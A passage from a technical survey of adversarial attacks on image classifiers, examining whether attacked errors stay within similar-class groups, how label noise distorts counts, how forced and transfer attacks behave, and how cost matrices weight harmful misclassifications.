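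On this evidence, errors concentrate among similar classes with or without an attack. Attacks mostly repeat the networks' ordinary pattern, though they may weaken it at the level of the broadest groups. A firm answer would require measuring this concentration for both attacked and ordinary errors in the same networks, which none of these studies did.

Human judgements support Peychev and colleagues' automated grouping fairly well. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five reviewers classify the 378 genuine errors of a large vision transformer, ViT-3B. The panel judged 242 of them (64.0%) to be fine-grained, meaning that the model confused two similar kinds of organism or object. The automated method identified 192 of these 242 as fine-grained, along with 32 errors that the panel had classified differently. The panel also loosely followed WordNet in its judgements. It called 80.9% of the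 errors fine-grained when the two classes shared a parent, and 54.3% when the classes were two levels further apart.

People also confuse similar classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* compares confusion matrices from 2020 for ResNet-50 and human annotators. The matrices are broadly similar, and the annotators do particularly badly on fine-grained classes.

### Wrong, missing and duplicate labels

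Vasudevan and colleagues found that of the 676 apparent mistakes ViT-3B made at first, 298 (44%) were correct or unclear, or the official label was itself the problem. Counting all 676 as errors would therefore reflect problems with the dataset as well as the network's mistakes.

The clean errors are the images on which the network and the label disagree, so faulty labels are overrepresented among them. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels alone explain up to 60% of a network's apparent errors. The attack starts from images on which the network and the label agree, which excludes many wrong labels but few missing or duplicate ones. Differences between the raw tables of clean and attacked errors would therefore partly reflect different amounts of label noise.

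Duplicate classes are the clearest case. Beyer and colleagues list "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a messier case. ImageNet has separate classes for "tabby" and "tiger cat", although most dictionaries treat every tiger cat as a tabby, and the "tiger cat" class also contains wild cats and tigers. When they ran a version of CLIP on the training images for "tiger cat", it labelled 57.2% of them "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and 6.9% "tiger cat". Felines have only 13 classes, so confusions between these three could noticeably change the felines' within-group share.

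Some images also lack labels for objects they contain. If a photograph labelled "ox" shows a barn as well and an attack changes the prediction to "barn", the new prediction is still correct. These missing labels often belong to a different group from the given label, while duplicate classes mostly lie within one group. Correcting the labels could therefore raise or lower the share of errors that stay within a group.

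Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set using six networks. They kept the official label where all six networks agreed with it, and asked five people about each candidate label for the other 24,889 images. This gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they discarded the 3,163 images left without a label. About 29% of the relabelled images contained several objects or had synonymous labels.

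The most thorough relabelling so far is in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026). Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave them groups of related classes and showed them the predictions of several models. The counts below come from that paper, and the last column adds a cautious way to treat each kind of image in an attack assessment.

| Images in the validation set | Number | Treatment |
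|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the official one | 28,685 | Keep |
| Several valid labels, including the official one | 15,279 | Keep only if every valid label counts as correct |
| One valid label, different from the official one | 2,763 | Drop |
| Several valid labels, none of them the official one | 1,387 | Drop |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | Drop |

The last three rows add up to 12.1% of the validation set, the share of official labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect.

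Relabelling is unreliable. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier efforts and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but that the reviewers fully agreed on only 33% of the whole validation set. Estimates of how many images should have several labels range from 11.0% to 33.3%. The highest estimate is from Volkov and colleagues, who at first tried to label every visible object. An assessor should therefore name the label set and its version.

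Dog breed labels are the hardest to correct. Beyer and colleagues found their new labels no better than the old ones for fine-grained classes, which their raters often could not tell apart. Volkov and colleagues' annotators included dog enthusiasts but no experts on wildlife. Still, mislabelled photographs cannot explain most of the confusion between breeds. A label error explains a within-group confusion only if the official breed is wrong, the network predicted that breed before the attack, and the attack changed the prediction to the true breed. With a label error rate anywhere near 12%, such cases could account for only a small part of an 84.6% share.

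### Removing the faults before counting

Peychev and colleagues removed label faults first, then looked for similar classes among the remaining errors. Sorting by group first would count a change from "laptop" to "notebook" as a within-group confusion, when it is a label fault.

Volkov and colleagues' rule for equivalent classes carries over directly to attacks. Let $L_i$ be the set of valid labels for image $i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ the list of equivalent pairs. The set of acceptable answers is

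$$L_i^* = L_i \cup \{\, b : \{a,b\} \in \mathcal{E} \text{ for some } a \in L_i \,\}.$$

If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk, $L_i$ contains "laptop" and "desk", and $L_i^*$ also contains "notebook". A changed label goes into the table of errors only if the new label is outside $L_i^*$. When one class contains another, the rule applies in only one direction. Peychev and colleagues accept "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because an animal with tusks may be a boar.

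The simplest procedure is to use only the 28,685 images in the first row of the table and merge the equivalent classes. The assessor applies the same filter to the clean errors and the attacked images, then calculates $c_G$ and $a_G$ from what remains.

The filter has two drawbacks. First, missing labels affect artifacts more than organisms, so it will probably remove more pictures of objects and increase the animals' contribution to total fooling. The within-group shares should change less, but reporting the number of images left in each group helps. Second, strong networks leave few clean errors to analyse. EfficientNetV2 is right on 93.8% of the 28,685 images, which leaves about 1,800 errors across 1,000 classes. That is enough to analyse dogs or birds, but not the four aircraft classes.

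Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also occur in the training set, always with a different label. Most show either classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar breeds, or several objects. A network trained on these copies has learned to give the images other labels, so they are unusually easy to attack. Requiring a correct prediction before the attack removes most of them, since ResNet-50 matched the validation label on only 26.9%, but it is easy to exclude all 797.

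### Adversarially trained networks

All the baselines so far come from networks trained on ordinary images. Adversarial training instead trains a network on attacked ones. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation attacks each training image with PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer.

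In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained networks on six datasets and computed their confusion matrices under attack. The matrices were roughly symmetrical, meaning that if a network often mistook class A for class B, it also often mistook B for A. The confused classes had similar shapes or belonged to the same superclass, such as 6 and 8 in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset of animals and vehicles, the network almost never mistook a dog for a truck.

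Robust networks therefore also tend to confuse similar classes, but ten-class datasets are weak evidence of how strong the tendency is. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a wrong label chosen at random for a cat would be another animal 56% of the time. Tian and colleagues report the same symmetry for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not the share of errors that fall among similar classes.

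They also found that robustness varies widely between classes. Under PGD, one of their CIFAR-10 networks recognised 71.6% of the automobiles but only 25.3% of the cats. On ImageNet, where they plotted 12 randomly chosen classes, the gap reached about 80 percentage points. A few vulnerable classes can therefore account for many of the successful attacks, as with universal perturbations. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the wrong labels predicted by robust networks to strengthen attacks.

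None of these studies compares the within-group share of a robust ImageNet network with that of an ordinary one, so it is unclear whether robust training raises or lowers it. Robust training could raise the share, because classes that have most features in common should be the hardest to keep apart under attack. If it mainly prevents confusion between dissimilar classes, similar classes will make up more of the attacks that still succeed, even as the total number falls. But *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) found that networks gained more robustness on a fine-grained dataset than on a coarse one. If the same were true of the similar classes within ImageNet, the share would fall. A difference between two datasets may have many causes, though, so the argument for a rise seems somewhat stronger.

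Testing this would require two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary images and one on attacked images, and a set of photographs that both classify correctly. The assessor should compare the two networks at the same $\epsilon$ and again at the same fooling rate. At the same $\epsilon$, the network trained on attacked images will fail on far fewer photographs, and those are likely to be the ones where a similar class already scored almost as high as the correct one.

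## Testing whether an attack can leave the group

An untargeted attack succeeds once it reaches any wrong label, so changing most dog labels to other dog breeds doesn't show that the classifier can still reliably recognise dogs. Testing this requires a second attack that succeeds only if the new label is outside the group. It should use the same images, network and perturbation limit as the first.

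Three rates then matter. Let $F$ be the share of images whose label the untargeted attack changes, $E_0$ the share that it moves out of their group, and $E_1$ the share that the forced attack moves out. The difference $F - E_0$ is the apparent protection, and the fraction of it that disappears under the forced attack is

$$r = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{F - E_0}.$$

Suppose the untargeted attack changes 95% of the labels but moves only 15% of the images out of their group. If the forced attack moves out 90%, $r$ is 75/80, or 94%, and the concentration among similar classes came almost entirely from the attacker's objective. If the forced attack moves out only 20%, $r$ is 6%, and the network seems to keep the groups separate. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, since a better attack might still move more images out.

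In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) compared the accuracy, speed and stability of twenty attacks of this kind, nineteen of them new. They studied these attacks because mistaking a Persian cat for a speed sign is a more serious error for a driving system than mistaking it for a Siamese cat.

### Leaving the group on ImageNet

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) has the clearest figures for ImageNet. They used 3,000 validation images, three per class, and divided the 1,000 classes into 11 groups based on WordNet. The group they call dogs has 130 classes, which is the number of canine classes in ImageNet. The largest group, devices, has 172.

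Against ResNet-50, Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method changed the label of every image but moved only 40.5% out of their group. It changed the labels of 336 of the 390 dog images (86%) to other dog classes, and DeepFool did the same for 352 (90%). The least-likely-class version of the basic iterative method also changed every label, and it moved 96.9% of the images out of their group, which makes $r$ about 95%. Some of the remaining 3.1% were probably not failures, because the least likely class can belong to the same group as the source class.

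Shamsabadi and colleagues tested P-FGSM, an attack that takes many small steps towards a class drawn at random from all but the most probable ones. With their 11 groups, a wrong label drawn at random lies outside the source group 89.7% of the time. P-FGSM, with full access to ResNet-50, moved the label outside the group on 89.8% of the images, which is about as often as a random target would lie there.

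Their own attack, FilterFool, names no target but bars every label in the source group $G$. Part of its objective is to minimise

$$L = \sum_{j \in G} \max(z_j, 0) \;-\; \max_{k \notin G} z_k,$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ for the attacked image. The first term adds up all the positive logits in the group, and the second is the highest logit outside it. For the earlier picture with logits of 7.8 for the husky, 7.6 for the Eskimo dog and 0.4 for the container ship, the loss is 15.4 − 0.4 = 15.0. Moving one unit of logit from the husky to the Eskimo dog leaves the loss at 15.0, so the attack gains nothing by replacing one dog with another. It has to lower both dogs or raise the ship.

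The rest of the objective makes the change look like an ordinary photo filter, such as one that sharpens detail or brightens dark areas. FilterFool moved 99.9% to 100% of the images out of their group on ResNet-50, depending on the filter. However, its changes are larger than those of attacks with a fixed bound. In a test, 33 viewers reported no difference between FilterFool's output and the plain filter's in about 83% of their answers, but this doesn't mean the output looked like the original photograph.

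Comparing objectives with the same filter avoids this problem. Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran FilterFool with each class as its own group, which makes the objective that of an ordinary untargeted attack. With one of the detail filters, this version left the correct label in ResNet-50's top five for 81.4% of images, compared with 90.6% for clean images. Switching to the group objective with the same filter lowered the share from 81.4% to 2.6%.

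An attack can also reach a distant label without removing the evidence for the source group. For example, a targeted attack can put "airplane" first and leave several dogs directly below it. Shamsabadi and colleagues extended their out-of-group measure from the first label to the top five and top ten, apparently requiring that none of those labels belong to the source group. The success rate of the least-likely-class attack fell from 95% for the first label to 75% for the top five and 58% for the top ten, while FilterFool's fell only from 100% to 97% and 95%.

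These success rates include attacks that corrected the network's mistakes. Shamsabadi and colleagues counted any change from the network's earlier prediction as a success, and ResNet-50 was right on only 72.6% of the clean images. After the basic iterative method had changed every predicted label, 8.2% of the images were labeled correctly. Many of these corrections probably stayed within a group and slightly inflated the apparent concentration. An assessor can easily exclude them by attacking only correctly classified images.

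### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

ResNet-50 had no defence in those tests. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of test on networks with and without adversarial training. It defines an adversarial example as hierarchical if the network classifies the original image correctly, the change is too small to notice, the new label is wrong, and the new label belongs to a different coarse class from the original one.

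The experiments used CIFAR-10, with its ten classes divided into animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 coarse classes of five. To test whether an attacker can reach any class outside the source group, the attack runs PGD towards one outside class at a time until it succeeds or runs out of targets. On CIFAR-100, there are up to 95 targets.

The rates below are for a bound of 8/255 and are calculated from the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report. They include images that the network misclassified even without an attack, so the first column gives the share that it put in the wrong group before any attack.

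| Dataset and training | Wrong group, clean images | Any wrong label, untargeted | Wrong group, untargeted | Wrong group, forced | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.1% | 100% | 20.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 17.4% | 100% | 75.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 2.5% | 52.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 30.2% | 78.6% | 62.2% | 75.4% | 80% |

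In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted attack made every label wrong, but about 80% of the images kept a label from the correct group, animals or vehicles. The forced attack moved every image into the other group, so the apparent protection disappeared completely. On ImageNet, it nearly disappeared.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the forced attack better. The attack moved 28.0% of the images into the wrong group, more than twice as many as the untargeted attack, but only about half as many as received some wrong label. Such a network is harder to fool into labeling a cat as a truck than as a dog, even when the attacker is aiming for the truck label.

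On CIFAR-100, adversarial training gave much less protection of this kind. One likely reason is that the dataset's coarse classes can be similar to each other. For example, sharks are grouped with fish but dolphins with aquatic mammals, and vehicles are split between two coarse classes. The forced attack could also try up to 95 targets, whereas the untargeted attack did no such search. An untargeted attack with as many attempts would probably have changed more labels, which would have raised $F$ and lowered $r$.

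Ma and colleagues also compared clean and attacked errors in the same networks, a comparison that is missing for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 84.5% of the ordinary network's clean errors stayed among the animals or among the vehicles, compared with 80.0% of its errors under the untargeted attack. On CIFAR-100, they report that 33.7% of clean errors and 36.8% of attacked errors stayed within the group. But the shares calculated from their accuracy figures are about 35% and 25%, so it isn't clear whether the attack made errors more or less likely to stay within the group. All four CIFAR-100 shares are far above the 4% that random wrong labels would give.

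One of their experiments shows that an untargeted attack can make the much weaker of two networks look better. They added a penalty for wrong coarse classes to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so that the network would learn to avoid serious mistakes. Under an ordinary untargeted attack, the new network put 87.4% of the images in the correct group, compared with 84.1% for standard adversarial training. Under the forced attack, the new network kept only 22.3% in the correct group, while the standard one kept 77.4%.

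The defence that Ma and colleagues propose splits the task. One network predicts the coarse class, and each coarse class has a further network that distinguishes its members. The probability of a fine class $y$ in coarse class $z$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

With adversarial training for every component, the share of images that withstood the forced attack rose from 72.0% to 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.2% to 52.3% on a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100. On the full CIFAR-100, the gain against the strongest version of the attack was 0.4 percentage points. That is four of the 1,000 images tested, so it could easily be chance, although Ma and colleagues call it significant. The split lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.6% to 48.5%.

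### Three attacks on a tree of species

Checking only whether a label leaves its group does not show how serious each exit is. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) measures how far the label moves. It uses iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species of animals, plants and other organisms. A tree groups the species by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom, with a common root above the kingdoms. Severity is the tree distance between the true and predicted species. It is 1 for two species in the same genus, 3 for two in the same order but different families, and 7 for two in different kingdoms.

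The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then adversarially trained on the species. The attacks were PGD and three variants that change only the loss. In the formulas below, $z_j$ is the logit of species $j$, $y$ is the true species and $d(y,j)$ is the tree distance. Each loss is the negative logarithm of a softmax over a restricted set, and the attack tries to raise it.

The lower hierarchical attack, LHA, considers only species within distance $h$:

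$$L_{\text{LHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \le h} e^{z_j}}$$

The greater hierarchical attack, GHA, considers the true species and those at distance $h$ or more:

$$L_{\text{GHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \ge h} e^{z_j}}$$

The node-based hierarchical attack, NHA, works with whole branches. At height 3, for example, each branch $k$ is an order. NHA represents it by its highest logit, $m_k = \max_{j \in k} z_j$, and attacks the branch $a$ that contains the true species:

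$$L_{\text{NHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{m_a}}{\sum_k e^{m_k}}$$

GHA and NHA both target distant labels, but GHA can still end on a nearby one. In the three-class example, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.5$ produced a picture with logits of 7.3 for the husky, 8.1 for the Eskimo dog and 3.9 for the ship. Suppose the tree has one branch for dogs and another for ships. GHA at height 2 then compares the ship only with the husky, which is 3.4 logits above it. It can push the ship past the husky and still leave "Eskimo dog" as the label. NHA at height 1 compares the ship with the highest dog, which is now the Eskimo dog, so it continues until no dog has a higher logit than the ship.

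In one set of tests, the average severity of all errors was 3.25 both before and after PGD, although accuracy fell from 29.6% to 11.1%. However, Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, so about 79% of the errors in the second average were on images they had not attacked.

We can separate the two kinds of error. Let $e_0$ and $s_0$ be the error rate and average severity before the attack, and $e_1$ and $s_1$ the same figures after it. The newly misclassified images then have an average severity of

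$$\frac{e_1 s_1 - e_0 s_0}{e_1 - e_0}.$$

With the figures above, this also gives about 3.25, plus or minus about 0.04 for rounding. PGD's mistakes were therefore about as severe as the network's ordinary ones.

The same calculation shows the effect of the three variants more clearly than the published averages do. The table is for a network with a clean accuracy of 31.4% and an average clean severity of 3.21, attacked with a bound of 4/255. The second and last columns are calculated from Jeanneret and colleagues' figures, and the last could be off by up to about 0.1 because of rounding.

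| Attack | Correct images that became wrong | Severity, all errors | Severity, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| LHA, height 1 | 53% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| LHA, height 3 | 56% | 3.02 | 2.3 |
| GHA, height 3 | 52% | 3.33 | 3.8 |
| GHA, height 6 | 41% | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| NHA, height 1 | 52% | 3.38 | 4.1 |
| NHA, height 3 | 48% | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| NHA, height 6 | 26% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

NHA at height 3 looks only 0.2 levels more severe than PGD across all errors, but the difference is more than one level among the new errors. In Jeanneret and colleagues' own measurement of the newly misclassified images, NHA's errors are 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe than PGD's, depending on the height.

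NHA also failed more often than PGD. At height 6, where it tries to change the kingdom, it caused errors on 26% of the correctly classified images, compared with 61% for PGD. An error that reaches another kingdom has a severity of 7 levels, but NHA's errors averaged only about 4.6, so many of them stayed within the same kingdom. This adversarially trained network therefore had some protection against the most distant confusions.

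LHA's results support the same view. At heights 5 and 6, LHA left out the most distant species and still reduced accuracy slightly more than PGD did, though the difference was at most about 0.1 percentage points. Distant species seem to contribute almost nothing to PGD's success, and Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that the gradients from these species even hinder the attack.

The amount of protection depends on the size of the perturbation. In the three-class example, the ship was much further away than the Eskimo dog, so an attacker with a tight limit could cause only the milder error. On iNaturalist-H with a bound of 4/255, NHA at height 6 caused 43% as many new errors as PGD. The figure rose to 54% at 6/255 and 61% at 8/255. Each bound had its own network, so the larger perturbation does not explain the whole trend, but the trend goes in the expected direction. Testing a single value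 of $\epsilon$ is therefore not enough to tell whether a network protects a group.

Jeanneret and colleagues also used the NHA loss at height 3 in AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. Average severity rose to 4.32, 4.63 and 4.92 for the three bounds. These figures are much higher than NHA's 3.41 partly because the combined attack also covered photographs classified as the wrong species but the right order, which the other tests had left alone.

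Their defence is a curriculum in which the network first learns to separate kingdoms, then phyla, and so on down to species, with each new class starting from the weights of its parent. Averaged over their attacks, this raised accuracy by 1.85 percentage points and lowered severity by 0.17 levels. In a direct comparison, average severity fell by 0.27 on clean images and by 0.24 under PGD. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from milder ordinary errors, and little from greater resistance to attacks that move predictions to distant classes.

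### When the attacker cannot see the network

All of these forced attacks had white-box access. An attacker who builds an image on one network and uses it against another has much less control over the label. The table compares how well five attacks from Shamsabadi and colleagues' study worked on ResNet-50, where they were built, and on ResNet-18, which was not used to build them. In these results, FilterFool used the nonlinear detail filter.

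| Attack | Labels changed, ResNet-50 | Of these, left the group | Labels changed, ResNet-18 | Of these, left the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 36% | 7.1% | 42% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 41% | 12.7% | 41% |
| Random target (P-FGSM) | 100% | 90% | 23.3% | 44% |
| Least likely class | 100% | 97% | 17.3% | 65% |
| FilterFool | 100% | 100% | 40.7% | 54% |

On ResNet-50, the random-target attack moved images out of the group more than twice as often as the basic iterative method. On ResNet-18, the two rates were almost equal, at 44% and 41%. Similarly, in Ozbulak and colleagues' transfer study, most canines were still classified as canines despite the random targets. When an image is transferred to another network, the attacker's choice of label matters much less than that network's tendency to confuse similar classes.

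FilterFool's group objective aims to move an image's label out of the whole source group, yet 46% of the labels it changed on ResNet-18 stayed inside the group. The objective still raised the rate of changed labels on other networks by 8% compared with the version that treats each class separately. Shamsabadi and colleagues explain that an image pushed far from its group on one network may be classified by another network as a different but similar class.

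Making a network output one particular distant label is even harder. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested this with 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. For each photograph, the researchers hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true class. For example, the attack had to get a pug classified as a sea lion and an Old English sheepdog as an abaya, a kind of robe.

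All the targeted images received the intended label on the network used to build them, but between 0% and 4% did on the other four networks. Those four networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images under untargeted attacks of about the same size. An attacker without access to a network could therefore usually make it misclassify an image, but almost never as the chosen class. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is larger than the maximum change of 16 in many other studies.

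To find the reason, the researchers mapped which labels appear as an image moves in two directions, along one network's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. Across the five networks, they found at most 21 labels in the plane, about 2% of ImageNet's classes, so a single step along the gradient has little chance of reaching any particular target label. The region of correct answers had a similar outline in all five networks, which explains why an image that leaves it on one network often leaves it on another. Further out, the networks gave different labels to the same image.

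Even so, the wrong labels were not random. When an image built on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave it the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also found that transferred examples tend to cause the same mistakes, though even similar models sometimes make different ones. They attribute the differences to networks making different use of patterns that predict a class but mean nothing to people. An attacker can expect some agreement between networks but cannot count on them to give a label the attacker chose.

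Attackers can improve their chances by building the image on several networks at once. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* built each image on four of the five networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network assigned the chosen distant label to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images. These images needed a larger average change, about 30. Without a target label, the attack fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time with a change of about 17.

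Untargeted transfer has since become the usual test of progress. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and compares them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a bound of 16/255. In that comparison, GRA, an untargeted attack built on ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of the images and a vision transformer on 46.3%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses an image generator to search for adversarial images and reports average fooling rates of 89.9% to 98.4% on unseen networks, apparently also without a target.

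We can infer little from these high rates about whether an attacker can choose a distant class. Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 steps in their benchmark and untargeted ones only 10, which suggests that targeted attacks remain much harder to transfer. But newer targeted attacks may well exceed the 0% to 4% rates from 2016, which came from single networks and a simple method. Those rates are best read as evidence of the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer in 2016.

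They also understate the risk of leaving the group, because an attacker may accept any label outside it. FilterFool moved 22.1% of the images out of their group on ResNet-18 and 28.7% on AlexNet, without targeting a particular label. A defender whose network is hidden from attackers should therefore measure the out-of-group rate on transferred images directly. If a network's weights are public and it has had no adversarial training, a high within-group share offers almost no reassurance, since the attacks forced to leave the group on ImageNet and CIFAR nearly always did.

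## Deciding whether a confusion between similar classes counts as a success

An attack may change a classifier's label from "husky" to "Eskimo dog", which is a similar class. This counts as a success if the score measures how easily an attacker can change the label, but it may not if the score measures how much harm the new label could do.

### Counting every change of label

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, start from the standard definition. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at an image $x$ if its label stays the same for every image $x'$ within the permitted distance:

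$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

The definition makes no exception for similar classes. A person sees the same husky before and after the attack, so the attack should not change the classifier's prediction. Mopuri and colleagues accept this as far as robustness is concerned.

Counting every change as a success also requires no class groups, thresholds or weights for different errors, so two laboratories that run the same attack on the same network and images should get the same success rate.

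A mild error can also indicate that worse ones are possible, because forced attacks on the undefended networks moved nearly every image out of its group. Mild errors are a less reliable sign of this for adversarially trained networks, since one of them kept most images in the right group even under the forced attack. For a network like that, the fooling rate alone overstates how many serious errors an attacker can cause.

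### Counting only serious changes

Researchers study adversarial attacks because the attacks could threaten security. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. They leave the question open, but they describe many of the successful attacks in their transfer study as "plausible misclassifications".

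*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) goes further and, for a different reason, calls it unreasonable to count "tiger shark" as a successful misclassification of a great white shark. The attacks it studies generate a new picture from a written description. This gives them so much freedom that they can easily cause confusion between similar species, so such a confusion doesn't show that they would work in practice. The paper therefore proposes scoring attacks with broader labels from a taxonomy.

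An error can be easy to cause and still do a lot of harm, so ease and harmlessness are separate reasons for discounting it. Discounting easy successes makes sense when comparing the strength of two attacks, but not when estimating the danger to users, for whom an easy attack is worse than a difficult one.

### Is the error plausible if the model had the right answer?

All seven networks in the transfer study had classified every clean image correctly. The attack then changed the answer without changing anything a person would use to tell the breeds apart. Calling the error "plausible" is misleading because it suggests that the picture was hard to classify and that anyone might have chosen the wrong breed. Similar breeds may be a plausible pair to confuse, but their similarity doesn't explain why the network switched from one to the other.

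A classifier's correct answer can be partly luck if it scored "husky" only slightly above "Eskimo dog". An assessor can check for this by adding random noise of the same size as the attack. If the noise changes the label about as often as the attack does, the classifier was close to guessing on that picture. Random noise generally causes far fewer errors than an attack, so these near-ties probably explain only a small part of the successes.

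Leino and Fredrikson defend a version of the plausibility argument that avoids this difficulty. They say that a mistake such as labelling a leopard as a jaguar can be understandable even if an adversary caused it. This claim concerns how much the error matters, and it can be true even if the classifier was right before the attack. But an understandable error is also harder to notice. Someone checking the output would immediately see that "container ship" is wrong for a photograph of a dog, but might well accept "Eskimo dog".

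### Similar classes that are costly to confuse

Speed-limit signs look almost the same apart from their digits. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort German speed signs into eight categories, with 98% and 98.5% accuracy on the test images. They then printed altered signs, including some designed to be read as 30 km/h, and fooled the sign-recognition system of a real car on the road. Any sensible grouping would put all eight speed limits together, so all these errors would be within-group confusions. The high accuracy on clean signs also shows that similar-looking classes are not always hard for a classifier to separate.

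ImageNet's 17 snake classes are a similar case. In 53% of the successful transfer attacks on them, the model classified the image as another snake. The classes include the harmless "green snake" and the highly venomous "green mamba". Confusing two venomous species can also be dangerous, because antivenoms work against specific snakes, as *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) points out.

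The organisers of a later round of the same competition built such differences into the score. *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the weights: 5 for mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one, 2 for the reverse, 2 for confusing two venomous species, and 1 for confusing two harmless ones. To suit this score, Hu and colleagues made their classifier answer with a venomous species whenever it was unsure and any of its five highest classes was venomous. This raised their score on the public leaderboard from 91.98% to 93.65%, although it must sometimes turn a correct "harmless" answer into a false alarm.

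The weights also depend on the direction of the error. Wu-Palmer similarity, tree distance and weight similarity are all symmetric, so none of them can count mistaking a mamba for a green snake as worse than the reverse.

Confusing dissimilar classes can be harmless. Container ships and mixing bowls are dissimilar by almost any measure, but an app that only needs to find photographs containing dogs will leave out a picture of a container ship whether it labels the ship correctly or as a mixing bowl.

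### Cost matrices

A cost matrix $C$ makes these judgements explicit. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of labelling an image of class $j$ as class $k$, with zeros on the diagonal for correct answers. The expected cost of an attack is the average over the attacked images:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{\,y_i,\;\hat{y}(x_i+\delta_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class and $\hat{y}(x_i+\delta_i)$ is the label after the attack. If every error has a cost of 1 and the classifier was right on all the clean images, the expected cost equals the fooling rate. If errors within a group have a cost of 0 and all others have a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the share of images whose label after the attack is outside the true class's group. Both scores are therefore special cases of a cost matrix, and both make assumptions about how harmful each error is.

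*FungiTastic* (2024), a dataset of fungus photographs, includes a matrix of penalties based on whether a species is safe to eat. Labelling a poisonous species as edible has a penalty of 100, and labelling an edible one as poisonous has a penalty of 1. Confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones has no penalty, however different they look. For example, there is no penalty for labelling a chanterelle, a yellow funnel, as a giant puffball, a white ball, because both are edible.

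Suppose two attacks each try to fool a classifier on 500 poisonous and 500 edible fungi, all of which it labelled correctly before the attack. The counts are invented, but the penalties for misclassification come from *FungiTastic*.

| Change of label | Cost each | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous to edible | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Edible to poisonous | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Poisonous to another poisonous | 0 | 470 | 100 |
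| Edible to another edible | 0 | 470 | 100 |
| All changes | | 950 | 400 |
| Total cost | | 505 | 10,100 |

Attack B has a lower fooling rate than attack A (40% versus 95%), but its expected loss per image is about twenty times as high (10.1 versus about 0.5). Almost all of the difference in loss comes from 95 additional poisonous fungi that the classifier labels as edible under attack B.

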